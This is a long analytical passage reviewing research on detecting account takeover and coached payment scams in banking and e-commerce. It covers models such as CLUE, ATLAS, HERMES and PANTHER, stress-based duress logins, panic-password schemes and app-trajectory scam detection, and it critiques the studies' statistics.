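In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020), Shah, Ho and colleagues began with 989 hijacked Microsoft Office 365 accounts at 120 organisations. Software from the security company Barracuda Networks had flagged each account, and the organisation's IT or security staff had confirmed the takeover. Since the owner and the attacker had both used the account, the researchers needed a way to tell their logins apart.

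For each account, they took one month of logins as the baseline. To keep the attacker out of it, they chose a month that ended a month before the first detected sign of trouble. They then applied a simple rule to later logins:

- A login from a country that is not in the baseline belongs to the attacker.
- A login from a new state or province in a familiar country belongs to the attacker if the device is also new.
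- Any other login belongs to the owner.

The rule could not work for 276 accounts that had no earlier logins. It found attacker logins in 653 of the other 713. Six organisations held 68% of those 653 accounts, so the team drew a more balanced sample of 159 accounts from 111 organisations.

To test the rule, they examined 54 sessions from 20 accounts by hand. The rule had attributed 34 sessions to attackers, 32 of them correctly, a precision of 94%. It found 32 of the 41 attacker sessions, or 78%. The paper gives a false alarm rate of 11%, but its table shows two errors among 13 owner sessions, which is 15%. One owner had logged in from a country where the employer had an office, and the other had switched to a newer device.

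The 94% precision applies only to accounts already known to be hijacked. An unfamiliar login to one of these is probably the attacker's, whereas in an ordinary account it is much more likely to be the owner's. The manual check also relied partly on the same evidence as the rule. The team first looked for separate signs of an attack, such as phishing emails sent within five hours of a login or two logins too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in time. Seven of the 34 sessions showed none of these signs. After a closer look, the team reclassified five of the seven as attacks, in some cases partly because the country or device was new, which raised precision from 79% to 94%.

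The study's most useful finding is that attackers often stay for days. In 51% of the 159 accounts, the attacker's first and last logins were at least a day apart, and in 37% they were at least a week apart. Eleven accounts sent phishing emails during the period, and seven of those sent the first one more than three days after the attacker's first login. A check that ran overnight, or one that waited for several days of evidence, could still have prevented much of the harm.

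These durations also depend on the rule. If the owner travelled abroad two weeks after a one-day attack, the attack would be measured as two weeks long. Attacker logins that the rule missed would make attacks look shorter than they were.

In 50 of the 159 accounts, the attacker's locations and internet providers changed substantially after a gap of at least a day. Shah and colleagues suspect that one group had broken in and sold the access to another, which may explain some of the long stays. Attackers also avoided changes that the owner would notice. The team found a password change close to attacker activity in only two accounts, so a detector that relied on password changes would have missed nearly all of these takeovers.

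Late detection probably helps less in banking than in office email. An email account stays useful to a criminal for weeks, but a thief who can empty a bank account today has less reason to wait. The criminals Cifas describes, who alter a customer's details gradually over several sessions, would be exceptions.

### Turning clicks into vectors

Shah and colleagues chose their two features, location and device, by hand. A system that looks for resemblance to past fraud can instead learn from thousands of labelled sessions which features matter, but it first has to turn each session into numbers.

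An early example is CLUE, which the Chinese online retailer JD.com used to check purchases. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Session-Based Fraud Detection in Online E-Commerce Transactions Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, described it in 2017. It works as follows:

1. The system takes the last 50 clicks before checkout. This usually covers the whole session, because the average session has only about seven clicks.
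2. It turns each click into a vector, which is a list of numbers. These record the time spent on the page, the device, the city, the type of page and the product category, among other things.
3. A further 25 numbers represent the product. The system learns them from which products customers view in the same session, so a phone and a power bank end up with similar numbers.
4. A recurrent neural network reads the vectors in order. It keeps a running summary of the session and revises it after every click.
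5. At checkout, the network turns the final summary into a risk score between 0 and 1.

CLUE was trained on 1.6 million sessions, including 8,000 that led to fraud complaints. Honest customers tended to compare similar products before buying one. Fraudsters often went straight to a virtual item, or clicked through unrelated products first.

The test used later sessions, of which one in 1,000 was fraudulent. With the threshold set to catch 30% of the fraud, 33.8% of CLUE's alarms were correct. That implies false alarms on about 0.06% of legitimate sessions, which is low enough to be practical even when fraud is this rare. However, 33.8% was the best result from 16 network sizes, and the second best was 29.0%, so luck may have contributed.

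Wang and colleagues report that CLUE was more than three times as good as existing methods. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the order of the clicks, because the older methods received only totals, such as the number of pages of each type and the time spent on them, and lacked the detailed product information that CLUE used. When the team removed this information from CLUE, its accuracy fell considerably.

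JD.com also had to keep retraining the model. Over one year, fraud was common in three product categories for four months, stopped in the fifth month, and reappeared in a different category in the tenth.

### Links between accounts

CLUE judges each session separately, but a thief who has taken over ten accounts may use the same laptop for all of them. Nayebi Kerdabadi, Byron and colleagues built ATLAS, a system that uses such connections, for the US bank Capital One (*Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection*, 2025). ATLAS covers sessions in which a customer attempts a high-risk transaction, such as transferring funds.

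ATLAS treats these sessions as points in a graph and draws a link from an earlier session to a later one if they share an account, a device or an internet address. When a new session arrives, the system does the following:

1. It collects the most recent sessions linked to the new one, up to a fixed number and within a fixed period.
2. It counts how many of these already have a known outcome and how many of those were fraudulent.
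3. A neural network averages the vectors of the linked sessions and combines the result with the new session's own vector. It repeats this so that information can also arrive from sessions two or more links away.
4. The network calculates a risk score.

The graph has more than 100 million sessions and about a billion links. The team trained the system on eight months of data, adjusted it on the next two and tested it on the following five. For each session, they used only the fraud labels that the bank would have had at that moment.

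They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 50%. Capital One's existing system, which scores each session in isolation, had an AUC of 79.83%. Adding the links raised it to 82.27%, and adding the known outcomes of linked sessions raised it to 84.46%. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from knowing whether the device, address or account had already featured in a fraud, which is a very blunt kind of resemblance.

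The paper's headline improvement of 6.38% is the relative gain for one of two customer segments. The overall gain is 5.8%, the figure in Capital One's own summary, *Spatio-temporal directed graph learning for Account Takeover fraud detection*. The paper also claims a cut of more than 50% in "customer friction" (extra checks on legitimate customers), but its results table has no figures for this.

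A follow-up study, *Dual-Scale Relational Graph Transformers for Ecosystem-Aware Fraud Detection* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Li and colleagues, 2026), does have them. It compared ATLAS with a successor, HERMES, on more than 130 million high-risk sessions from a large US financial institution. HERMES examines the links in more detail and also uses daily summaries of fraud across the institution, such as whether fraud is rising or moving between channels. The last column below assumes that 0.1% of sessions were fraudulent. The real share was lower, so the true numbers would be higher.

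| Model | AUC | Share of sessions flagged to catch half of the fraud | Share of fraud caught when flagging 5% of sessions | Sessions flagged per fraud caught, at half of the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 80.3% | 9.7% | 39.2% | 193 |
| Sequence model without links | 82.0% | 9.2% | 39.6% | 185 |
| ATLAS | 84.0% | 6.3% | 46.9% | 127 |
| HERMES | 85.1% | 5.4% | 48.9% | 107 |

In this test, ATLAS cut the number of flagged sessions by 35% and HERMES cut it by 44%. The sequence model barely improved on the existing system, which suggests that for detecting account takeover, knowing which accounts, devices and addresses are connected to earlier fraud can be more useful than modelling the sequence better.

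Even HERMES flags more than 100 sessions for each fraud it catches, which is acceptable only if a flag leads to a light check. CLUE's precision was much higher, but the two results are not comparable. CLUE's data, from JD.com, covered all kinds of purchases and included stolen cards as well as hijacked accounts, and its threshold was set to catch 30% of the fraud instead of half.

### Predicting the next payment

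*PANTHER* (2025) describes a system at WeChat Pay, the payment service of the Chinese company Tencent, that uses both departure from habit and resemblance to past fraud. It first learns habits from 5.3 billion payments by 38 million users, without fraud labels. Each payment becomes a single token that combines the payment method, amount range, merchant type and merchant risk level, for example "credit card, $50–100, fuel, low risk". Of about two million possible combinations, the system keeps the 60,000 most common, which cover over 96% of payments, and treats the rest as "unknown". It then learns to predict each user's next payment from the earlier ones, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

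A second model, trained on fraud labels, classifies each new payment as suspicious or not. Its inputs are the payment's details, the user's last 100 payments, a summary of the user's long-term habits, and a measure of how far the payment differs from the prediction.

The first model's top guess is right 24.5% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a standard model of the same general type. About three payments in four still differ from the top guess, so an alarm that went off at every wrong prediction would be useless. The second model therefore learns which departures from habit tend to accompany fraud.

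WeChat Pay tested the system on live payments for ten days. Among the 0.01% of payments with the highest risk scores, it found 109.5% more of the fraud than the previous system did. The gain was 38.6% among the top 0.1% of payments and 12.1% among the top 1%. These gains are relative, so an increase of 38.6% could mean that the share of fraud caught rose from 10% to 13.9%, or from 50% to 69.3%.

A merchant who receives unusual payments from many customers may be dishonest, though a single unusual payment is weak evidence of this. The same team measured how unusual each payment was for the customer who made it, adjusting for how much that customer's spending normally varied, and combined the results by merchant. Of the merchants this method flagged as high risk, 76% were high risk, compared with 50% under the previous method.

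In *SeqLLM*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model to read payment records together with text. The system mainly screens WeChat Pay's merchants, so most of the evidence concerns dishonest sellers rather than account takeover. In one example, a shop registered as a clothing store sells jade through livestreams and asks buyers to pay by scanning a code sent in a private chat. The wording of its profile and complaints is suspicious but inconclusive. Its payments look ordinary except that they cluster at night and come from elderly buyers in many provinces.

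SeqLLM represents each payment by about nine tokens, one for each detail, such as the time or the amount. In training, it reads roughly the first 70% of a merchant's record and learns to generate the rest. It is then trained on merchants labelled as risky or safe. Of the 0.1% of merchants with the highest scores, 79.2% were risky when the model had both text and payments, compared with 70.1% with text alone and 20.1% with payments alone. Payment behaviour was therefore much weaker evidence than text here, though adding it to the text improved the results.

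For three months, the team ran SeqLLM alongside WeChat Pay's existing text-only model without using the test scores in any decisions. About 97.5% of the merchants SeqLLM selected turned out to be risky, compared with 92.0% for the existing model. Giving a version of the existing model the payment records as ordinary text lowered the figure to 83.0%. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the length of the records, which contained up to 1,000 payments and tens of thousands of words or word fragments.

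In a second test, closer to customer fraud, the team used the vectors that SeqLLM had learned for payment events as the starting point for a separate fraud detector. They randomly assigned users to the old or new version of the detector for three months. With the new version, precision among the 0.01% of cases with the highest scores was 26.8 percentage points higher, and the share of all fraud that fell within the top 1% was 33.1 points higher. WeChat Pay withheld the absolute values.

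### What company tests leave open

Tests like these have a large advantage over the experiment with UNIX users because they involve real criminals and real rates of fraud. But outsiders cannot check them, since the data is private. The WeChat Pay team did release PANTHER's code and test it on a public dataset of card payments, where it raised a standard score combining precision and detection from 0.888 to 0.911. That dataset is synthetic, however, so the result is weak evidence of how well PANTHER detects real thieves.

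Without absolute values, a reader can't work out how many honest customers a system would disturb for each fraud it catches. The two WeChat Pay fraud tests also give only a single total for fraud, so their gains might come mostly from account takeovers or mostly from scams in which the real customer makes the payment. A bank would need to know which before copying the design. Catching a higher share of fraud also may not save much money if the additional cases are small.

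Criminals may also adapt after a new system goes live. HERMES kept its advantage in each of four test months, but the criminals in those records faced the institution's existing defences and had no reason to avoid HERMES. WeChat Pay's three-month live test of the new vectors is better evidence on this point, although half the users in the test still had the old version, so criminals had less reason to change their methods.

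### Late, missing and biased labels

The delay before anyone identifies a fraud affects both what a system learns and how well it appears to perform. In *Forecasting Suspicious Account Activity at Large-Scale Online Service Providers*, Halawa, Ripeanu and colleagues (2018) tried to predict which accounts at a very large online service would later be flagged as suspicious. They wanted to find users whose normal behaviour made them likely victims. But the service needed time to notice a takeover, so an account's activity just before a flag might already be the attacker's. They therefore left a gap between the behaviour used to train the model and the period in which they collected the flags. Using one week of logins, the system identified 51% of the accounts the service flagged during a 30-day period up to a month later, with a precision of 18% and a false alarm rate of 0.49%.

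Late labels also limit the information a system has when it scores a session. If a thief uses one laptop to enter 50 accounts in an afternoon, ATLAS can link the accounts, but it will have no fraud labels for those sessions until the victims complain or the bank investigates. Labels from past sessions therefore help most against criminals who reuse their equipment for weeks.

A company can wait for more reports before it trains or tests a model. WeChat Pay waited 14 days in its test of the fraud detector and 30 days when it labelled merchants. But waiting makes the training data older, which is a disadvantage when fraud changes as quickly as it did at JD.com.

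Some fraud is never labelled. JD.com counted an order as fraudulent only if it appeared in the company's database of complaints, which Wang and colleagues admit was "quite incomplete". Halawa and colleagues likewise say that an unflagged account in their data was not necessarily clean.

When a victim never reports a fraud, the company counts a correct flag as a false alarm and may train the next version of the model on that fraud as an example of honest behaviour. Unreported fraud can also make a detector look better than it is. If victims are less likely to notice subtle frauds, and the detector misses them too, nobody will count those misses.

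Labels are biased when some kinds of fraud are more likely to be labelled than others. The hijacked office accounts, for example, all came from cases that Barracuda's software had already caught. Attackers who evaded it are absent from the data, and they may have stayed in the accounts longer than those it caught. At WeChat Pay, a merchant counted as risky if the company's existing risk system or users' reports of harm confirmed it. Li and colleagues say that this system operated independently of the models they were comparing, but a dishonest merchant that the system missed and no user reported would still have counted as safe.

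A detector can also affect its own future labels. If a bank blocks a payment and nobody investigates, the bank will not find out whether it stopped a thief or an honest customer. If it records every blocked payment as fraud, the next model trained on those records will repeat the detector's mistakes.

One remedy for missing labels is to extend existing labels to linked accounts. *Identifying Linked Fraudulent Activities Using GraphConvolution Network* (2021) describes a system that links accounts that share a feature. Once investigators establish that the same outsider has entered several of them, the system labels the whole cluster as account takeover, so one victim's report can expose the other takeovers. It is difficult to establish that the person is an outsider, because a family tablet or a library's internet connection also links accounts. ATLAS uses links more cautiously, giving its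 neural network the number of fraudulent sessions among the linked ones and letting the network learn how much weight to give it.

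## Signs that the real customer is being directed

A takeover detector looks for evidence that someone other than the account holder is operating the account. During a "safe account" call there is none, so the rule that picked out attackers in hijacked office accounts would correctly attribute the session to the owner. Mazor (2020), in *Authorised push payment fraud*, says such scams are hard to detect because the user is genuine, the device is familiar and the location is valid, and notes that the victim can also supply a one-time passcode. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) adds cookies and timing to the indicators that look legitimate.

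A familiar device can help the criminal. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of honest sessions and 95% of scam sessions come from a device the bank knows, but only 10% of account takeovers do. A known device then cuts the odds of a takeover to about a tenth and leaves the odds of a scam unchanged. If the bank uses a single score for both kinds of fraud, the known device may cancel out warning signs such as a raised limit and a new payee. The bank needs a separate score for scams, built from signs that differ between a customer acting alone and one taking instructions.

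### What coaching does to a session

Mazor was chief operating officer of BioCatch, the seller of behavioural fraud detection whose figures on active calls appeared earlier. BioCatch worked with several banks to find out how sessions change when a criminal is directing the customer. The first five signs in the table below come from Mazor. The third column gives an innocent explanation for each sign.

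| Sign | Supposed cause | Honest customer who also shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually long session | The victim keeps stopping to listen | Someone using a new app for the first time |
| Aimless mouse movement | The victim fiddles while waiting for instructions | Someone hunting for an invoice |
| Typing in short bursts | The caller reads out the account number in pieces | Someone copying the number from paper |
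| Delay before a simple click, such as "submit" | The victim has doubts or is waiting to be told | A careful person making a large payment |
| Phone repeatedly changes orientation | The victim lifts it to listen and lowers it to type | Someone checking the details with a spouse by phone |
| Active call | The caller gives instructions live | Someone confirming an amount with a builder |
| Screen sharing | The caller watches what the victim does | Someone getting help from a relative |

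Dictated typing is the sign with the clearest mechanism. A British account number has eight digits, and a caller will usually read them out in groups, pausing for the victim to catch up. The gaps between keystrokes should be short within a group and long between groups, whereas someone who knows the number by heart types more evenly. But people copying from an invoice also pause every few digits to look up, so the rhythm is better evidence that the number is unfamiliar than that a criminal is reading it out. The rhythm is also absent if the criminal texts the number for the victim to paste, and it appears only on the first payment because the bank then saves the payee.

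A live call makes the victim wait, type from dictation and move the phone, so all four signs together may be little more evidence than the call alone. The phone may not move if the victim uses a headset, and most of the signs disappear if the criminal sent his instructions by message the night before.

Most published figures on coaching come from companies that sell tools to detect it. Mazor reports that coached sessions are significantly longer and that hesitation increases by a statistically significant amount on average, but gives no rates for either. Significance is a weak standard here. With millions of sessions, a bank could establish that victims take 2.3 seconds on average to press "submit" and other customers 2.0, but the difference would be useless for judging one person if ordinary customers take anywhere from one second to ten. Sloane, a payments analyst at Mercator Advisory Group,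 quotes the same active-call figures that BioCatch published, so the two sources provide only one measurement. According to the passage Sloane quotes, no single behaviour implies social engineering.

Phone makers and banks have begun to act on some of these signs. In 2025 Google announced a trial on Android phones with the British banks Monzo, NatWest and Revolut. The phone shows a warning if the customer opens the banking app while sharing the screen during a call with an unknown contact. This simple rule relies on a combination of events and needs no history of the customer. According to Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*, the trial helped thousands of people hang up on potentially costly calls, and the company has since extended the feature to most major UK banks. The announcement doesn't give the number of warnings shown to people whose helper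 was honest, or the number of victims who never saw one, so readers can't calculate a false alarm rate or a detection rate from it.

Adoption has continued. Google expanded its safeguards against phone and screen-sharing scams in October 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*). A month later, the Indonesian bank BCA added call detection to its two mobile apps (Prayoga, 2026, *Cegah Penipuan Via Telepon, Bank Hadirkan Teknologi Deteksi Panggilan di Mobile Banking*). These decisions show that the companies think the signs are worth using. To find out how well the signs work, an outsider would need to know how often each one appears in confirmed scam sessions and in honest sessions, preferably for each type of scam.

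With remote control, the caller moves the pointer and fills in the form himself on the victim's device. A detector can therefore look for differences between his mouse movements and typing and her usual patterns. With screen sharing, the victim does everything herself, so the bank has to rely on detecting the screen sharing itself and signs of coaching.

### Inferring coercion from stress

Mazor describes the aim as determining the user's intent and emotional state. Most of the signs in the table don't require any emotion, though. A calm person taking dictation pauses in the same places as a frightened one. A bank that wants to detect coercion, in the strict sense of a threat, from the victim's fear needs a different argument:

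1. People who act under a threat are under stress.
2. Stress changes something the bank can record, such as typing.
3. Similar changes are rare among customers who are acting freely.

The second premise is the easiest to test. In *An Investigation into Keystroke Dynamics and Heart Rate Variability as Indicators of Stress*, Unni, Gowda and Smeaton (2021) recorded two people at their laptops while an armband tracked their heartbeats. Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, tends to fall under stress. For each five-minute window, the team compared this variability with the time each person took to type the ten most common letter pairs in English, such as "th" and "er". Across about 50,000 keystrokes, they found little correlation for either person.

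Two people are too few to settle the matter, and Unni and colleagues suspect that other measures of typing would work better. Their data shows why the task is difficult. One participant averaged 476 milliseconds between "r" and "e" but under 105 for every other letter pair, with no obvious connection to stress. Only 44% of that person's windows contained any of the ten pairs, even though the recordings came from planned writing sessions. A customer in a banking app types less than that, entering a name, some digits and perhaps a reference.

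Other experiments have had more success. Unni and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Epp, Lippold and Mandryk that used typing rhythm to classify people as nervous, hesitant, relaxed or tired, among other states, with 77% to 88% accuracy. The participants reported their own emotions, which people don't always do accurately.

*Insider Threat Detection Based on Stress Recognition Using Keystroke Dynamics* (Sultanov and Kogos, 2020) reports the highest figures. Eight students played a dishonest employee in three tasks, such as copying confidential salaries from a colleague's computer, and an honest one in three others. The best classifier was right 88% of the time, and the best anomaly detector, which learned only from the honest tasks, was right every time. These rates are consistent with a test of just 16 recordings for the classifier, 14 of them classified correctly, and 32 for the anomaly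 detector, which also rejected 19% of the honest recordings it had learned from.

The design has two larger faults. Only the dishonest tasks had a time limit, so the students may have typed differently because they were hurried or because the text was different. And when a recording lacked a letter combination, Sultanov and Kogos filled the gap with the median for its own group, "stressed" or "not stressed", so the filled-in values revealed the label the models were supposed to predict.

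Their stressed students also typed faster, whereas Mazor's victims slow down and hesitate. Both findings could be true, since a deadline speeds people up and waiting for a caller's next sentence slows them down. But a bank that trained a detector on those students would be looking for faster typing, which is the wrong change in a customer who is listening to a criminal.

### Logins designed to fail under duress

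Some researchers have measured the body directly, to build a login that a frightened person cannot complete. In 2010 Gupta and Gao, in *Fighting Coercion Attacks in Key Generation using Skin Conductance*, proposed one that combines a spoken password with skin conductance. Skin carries a small electric current better when a person is stressed, and the change is fast and involuntary. The system works as follows:

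1. While calm, the user speaks the password several times and rests her fingers on sensors.
2. The system converts the readings into a string of ones and zeros and builds a table with two entries for each position in the string. Where her readings are consistent, the entry for her usual value holds a genuine piece of a cryptographic key and the other holds random data. Where they vary too much, both entries hold genuine pieces.
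3. At each login, her new readings select one entry for every position, and the system joins the pieces, allowing for a few errors.
4. If fear has changed enough of the readings, the pieces do not produce the key and she stays locked out.

Gupta and Gao hope that a robber who knows this will see no point in threatening anyone. They acknowledge that a robber who doesn't know it could be dangerous to the user, but they don't address that problem.

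The researchers recruited 43 students and used the results from 39. In one experiment, the students first looked at pleasant landscapes and then watched a horror film while a fake heartbeat sped up. In the other, they typed sentences after a warning that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer and lose all the data. The computer restarted after three minutes whatever they did, and a researcher then came in and accused them of negligence. Many were visibly nervous, and some confessed to pressing the key.

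In the second experiment, Gupta and Gao report 3.2% false positives and 2.2% false negatives for skin conductance alone at one pair of settings. By "false positive" they mean a stressed user who gets in, which is a miss for a duress detector. The detection rate was therefore 96.8% and the false alarm rate 2.2%. Errors were more common with the horror film, which barely changed many students' skin conductance. When the system also used voice, it accepted between 6% and 22% of the attempts it should have rejected, depending on the settings.

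A false accusation about a laptop is much milder than a threat. The students feared embarrassment or perhaps a bill, and they could leave. Four of them took off the sensors when they became nervous, which removed some of the strongest reactions from the data. A victim held at knifepoint may be far more frightened, which would make detection easier, but a threat can also last for hours or years, and people may become numb or used to it. Gupta and Gao note that an attacker could also sedate the victim. A later study by Gupta, Ding and Gao, *Coercion Resistance in Authentication Responsibility Shifting*, found involuntary changes in skin conductance in people coerced into helping an attacker regain access to someone else's account. That is closer to the coercion this section is about, though a user study has to stop well short of real danger.

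Wolotsky, Husain and Choe (2016) tried music instead in *Chill-Pass*. The user registers a piece that gives them "chills", and at login the system plays a one-minute segment while recording heart rate and brain waves. The researchers expect coercion to disrupt the response, because stress affects the brain differently from intensely pleasurable music. They tested five students and report 91.76% accuracy.

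That figure measures only whether the system could tell the students apart. Wolotsky and colleagues never introduced coercion, which they considered unethical, and relied on earlier research about stress. The "100 authentication attempts" were comparisons of 20 later recordings with each of the five registered ones. Wolotsky and colleagues left out 15 in which the right student heard the wrong music, and the system classified 78 of the remaining 85 correctly. It accepted all five genuine attempts but also seven of the 80 by other students. A system that rejected every attempt would have been right in 80 of the 85, or 94%.

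The system accepted ten of the 15 excluded comparisons, which suggests that it partly recognised each student's ordinary heart rate and brain waves and didn't always depend on the response to the chosen music. Coercion is supposed to disrupt that response, so some coerced users might still get in.

### Frightened honest customers and calm victims

The third premise, that signs of stress are rare among customers who are acting freely, is the least plausible. People can be stressed when they pay bail, hospital bills or overdue rent, or when they transfer a house deposit on the last possible afternoon, and some are anxious every time they see their balance. Gupta and Gao took their calm readings from students sitting in a quiet, air-conditioned office. They did not test people who were sad, angry or happy, and they expect their system to lock out such users more often.

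Even at the laboratory error rates, most of a bank's alarms would be false. With a detection rate of 96.8% and a false alarm rate of 2.2%, an alarm is 44 times as likely in a session involving a threat as in one without. If one session in 20,000 involved a threat, about one alarm in 450 would be real. If a fifth of honest customers making large payments were as stressed as the students, the ratio of 44 would fall below 5. The true base rate is unknown, because the fraud statistics don't count payments made under threat.

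Stress is also ambiguous. Sultanov and Kogos treat it as a sign of wrongdoing by an employee, while Gupta and Gao treat it as a sign that someone is forcing the user to act. A money mule afraid of being caught and a woman afraid of her partner might produce the same reading, but the bank should respond to them in opposite ways.

Many scam victims would show no signs of pressure. Of the four tendencies that Axiom Economics found fraudsters exploiting, only quick decision-making depends on it. A victim who trusts an investment adviser or believes they have found a bargain may be cheerful. Romance victims often pay repeatedly, so by the eighth transfer the payee is familiar and the payment may be routine. If the criminal isn't on the line during the payment, the signs of coaching are missing too, and the bank can only look at the pattern of payments over weeks.

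### Letting the victim signal

Panic passwords are meant to let a person who knows she is acting under a threat tell the bank without the coercer noticing. In the usual scheme, she has an ordinary password and a second one that appears to work normally but also alerts the bank that she is under duress. The bank can then react in secret, for example by calling the police, or change what she and the coercer see, for example by lowering the amount she can withdraw.

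A panic password avoids the guesswork about stress, because an honest customer in a panic has no reason to enter one. It doesn't help a victim of deception, such as the woman on the "safe account" call, who would enter her ordinary password because she believes the caller is protecting her. Panic passwords and signs of coaching therefore identify mostly different victims.

In 2008 Clark and Hengartner, in *Panic Passwords*, asked what happens when the coercer knows about the scheme. They assume that he can watch what the victim types, force her to log in repeatedly, and make her write down all her passwords so that he can choose the order. What he gains depends on what he wants:

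- **A burglar wants no silent alarm at all.** Making the victim enter both codes guarantees one. His best strategy is to make her reveal both and pick one at random, which works half the time. Giving her more panic codes lowers his chances.
- **A robber at a cash machine wants one successful withdrawal and expects to be gone before the police arrive.** Suppose the panic code makes the machine issue marked notes. He makes her withdraw money twice with different codes, and one of the two bundles will be good. The two-password scheme fails completely.

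Clark and Hengartner's remedy for the robber is to lock the account whenever somebody uses two different valid passwords, in either order, within a set period. The lock has to last longer than the robber can risk staying. The change of password has to trigger it, because if the panic password alone locked the account, he could threaten to hurt the victim unless she entered one that didn't. The scheme still fails if he knows that she logged in normally a few minutes earlier, because any password that then causes a lock must be the panic one.

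These ideas have not been tested at cash machines. The Federal Trade Commission's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) found that no machine had ever used an emergency PIN, despite a persistent rumour that entering a PIN backwards summons the police. Joseph Zingher, who patented such a system in 1998, failed to sell it to banks in three American states, and banks in Kansas turned down even a free trial. One in a hundred four-digit PINs, such as 2222 or 4334, reads the same both ways, so reversing it would not signal an emergency. Zingher's version used a different rule for these, turning 2222 into 3333 and 4334 into 3443, which a frightened customer would have to remember.

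The Federal Trade Commission thought that emergency PINs might not deter much crime and might sometimes put customers in more danger, but it had too little data to be sure. It couldn't even tell how many robberies a PIN could help in, because police records often didn't show whether the robber had approached before or after the withdrawal. According to the broadcaster 10TV, the manufacturer Diebold Nixdorf has never put duress codes in its machines and knows of no other maker that has.

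### A partner who stands beside the user

Suppose a man knows his wife's phone passcode and banking PIN, checks her balance every evening, and stands next to her on payday while she transfers most of her wages to him. She is afraid of what he will do if she refuses. Clark and Hengartner would call him a persistent coercer, and give "an intrusive partner" as an example.

The signs of coaching work because the criminal is usually somewhere else, so he needs a phone call to give instructions and a shared screen to check that the victim is following them. A husband who coerces his wife can look over her shoulder. He is already a saved payee, so she doesn't have to type an account number, and after a few months of transfers the session may take her 30 seconds. If he takes the phone and makes the transfer himself, the device and PIN still match. His typing may differ from hers, but if he has used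 the app since she installed it, the bank's baseline already includes both of them, as it would for a couple who share a phone willingly.

Signs of stress are no more helpful. If she is afraid every payday, a model of her normal behaviour will include the fear. The start of the control might be easier to detect, because her wages begin to leave the account each month and her own spending falls. A running total could pick up that change, but the bank could not tell from it whether he had threatened her or the couple had decided to pay their bills from his account.

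A panic password may not protect a customer from a coercer who lives with her. The bank has to tell customers about the feature, so he would probably know about it, and he would have time to make her log in with every password she has. A false balance would not fool him because he would have seen the real one recently. He could also wait out an account lock, which would cut her off from her own money. Clark and Hengartner raise a similar objection for online voting, where a coercer could stop someone from voting by repeatedly forcing her to lock herself out.

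One defence against a persistent coercer is to give the victim a practically unlimited supply of panic passwords. In one version, the victim's real password is five words from a dictionary, any other five dictionary words signal duress, and anything else is an error. A dictionary of 25,000 words allows about 10 sextillion (10²²) combinations, so the coercer can never exhaust them. Many typing mistakes will produce a non-word, which triggers an ordinary error message instead of an alarm.

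This suits voting because the coercer can't see whether the server counted the ballot. With a bank transfer, the husband can check his own account to see whether the money has arrived. If the bank blocks or delays the payment, he may guess why. The bank could instead let the payment through and record the signal where neither of them can see it. She would lose that month's wages, but the bank would have information it couldn't get from behavioural data.

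A woman whose husband watches her phone would still need to set up the password without him. Clark and Hengartner warn that a coercer can get around any such scheme by forcing the victim to reset her password. For serious cases, they see no alternative to creating and changing passwords in person somewhere free of coercion, such as a bank branch. The woman may be able to visit a branch alone, or her husband may insist on coming too.

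## Scams as a series of stages: recognising one before the payment

Signs of coaching appear mostly in the session when the victim pays, and by then a criminal may have spent weeks preparing her. Early detection means identifying a scam from an incomplete trajectory, before the victim sends the money. An earlier decision leaves more time to act but rests on less evidence.

Many longer scams go through similar stages. The table shows an invented investment scam.

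| Day | Stage | What happens | Who might have a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contact | A woman replies to a man's post on a social network | The social network |
| 2–6 | Trust | They chat every day, and she mentions her trading profits | The social network |
| 7 | Move to another channel | She adds him to an "investors' group" in a messaging app | The messaging company |
| 9 | Small request | He installs a trading app, pays in £100 and withdraws £120 | The app store and his bank |
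| 15 | Large request | He sends £9,000 to join a "premium" fund | His bank |

Each step can also happen innocently, and no single company has a record of them all. The bank has records of only the last two, and the first of those looks like a small investment that paid off. When the conversation moves to another channel, the company that saw it begin can no longer follow it. The man's phone is the only place where all five stages leave a trace, so several research teams have tried to detect scams there.

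Not every scam follows this pattern. The "safe account" caller went from contact to the large request in nine minutes, and many purchase scams need little more than an advertisement.

### Following app use over two weeks

In *ORACLE*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise scams from a record of app use. They assembled 3,061 trajectories covering 95 apps and 12 types of scam, averaging 96 events over 15 days. Each event gives the type of app, whether the user opened, closed or used it, and a short description. The median trajectory has only seven events that belong to the scam.

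Their system, also called ORACLE, works as follows:

1. One model extracts names, phone numbers and similar details from each new event and writes a short summary.
2. The system files the summary under the person involved. A recruiter's message on day 2 and a transfer to the same name on day 12 therefore end up together.
3. After every five events, the system takes the latest ten and looks up earlier events involving the same people. A list of common scam patterns helps it choose the relevant ones.
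4. A language model estimates the probability of a scam from the ten events and the retrieved history. The system raises an alert if the probability exceeds a threshold.
5. The system uses suspicious cases to update its list of patterns.

The team used a larger model to train the language model in step 4. The larger model also received a note on how the scam later developed, and the smaller model learned to make similar judgements without the note.

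Gao and colleagues used four measures to compare ORACLE with several general-purpose language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 2025. A "window" is ten consecutive events.

| Measure | What it counts | ORACLE | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Scams that set off at least one alert while under way | 63.8% | 73.4% |
| False alert rate | Windows ending before or after the scam that set off an alert | 14.8% | 13.9% |
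| Earliness | How far through the scam the first alert came, counting a missed scam as 100% | 44.5% | 50.7% |
| Consistency | Windows showing a large part of the scam that set off an alert | 76.5% | 70.7% |

The earliness figures combine late alerts with missed scams. Among the scams each model caught, the first alert came on average about 13% of the way through for ORACLE and about 33% for GPT-5.1. But ORACLE missed 36% of scams, compared with 27% for GPT-5.1. The two models caught different sets of scams, so ORACLE may look early partly because it missed the ones whose warning signs appeared later.

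ORACLE's consistency can exceed its hit rate because consistency excludes scams that no window showed a large enough part of. The two figures imply that it excludes at least a sixth of the scams.

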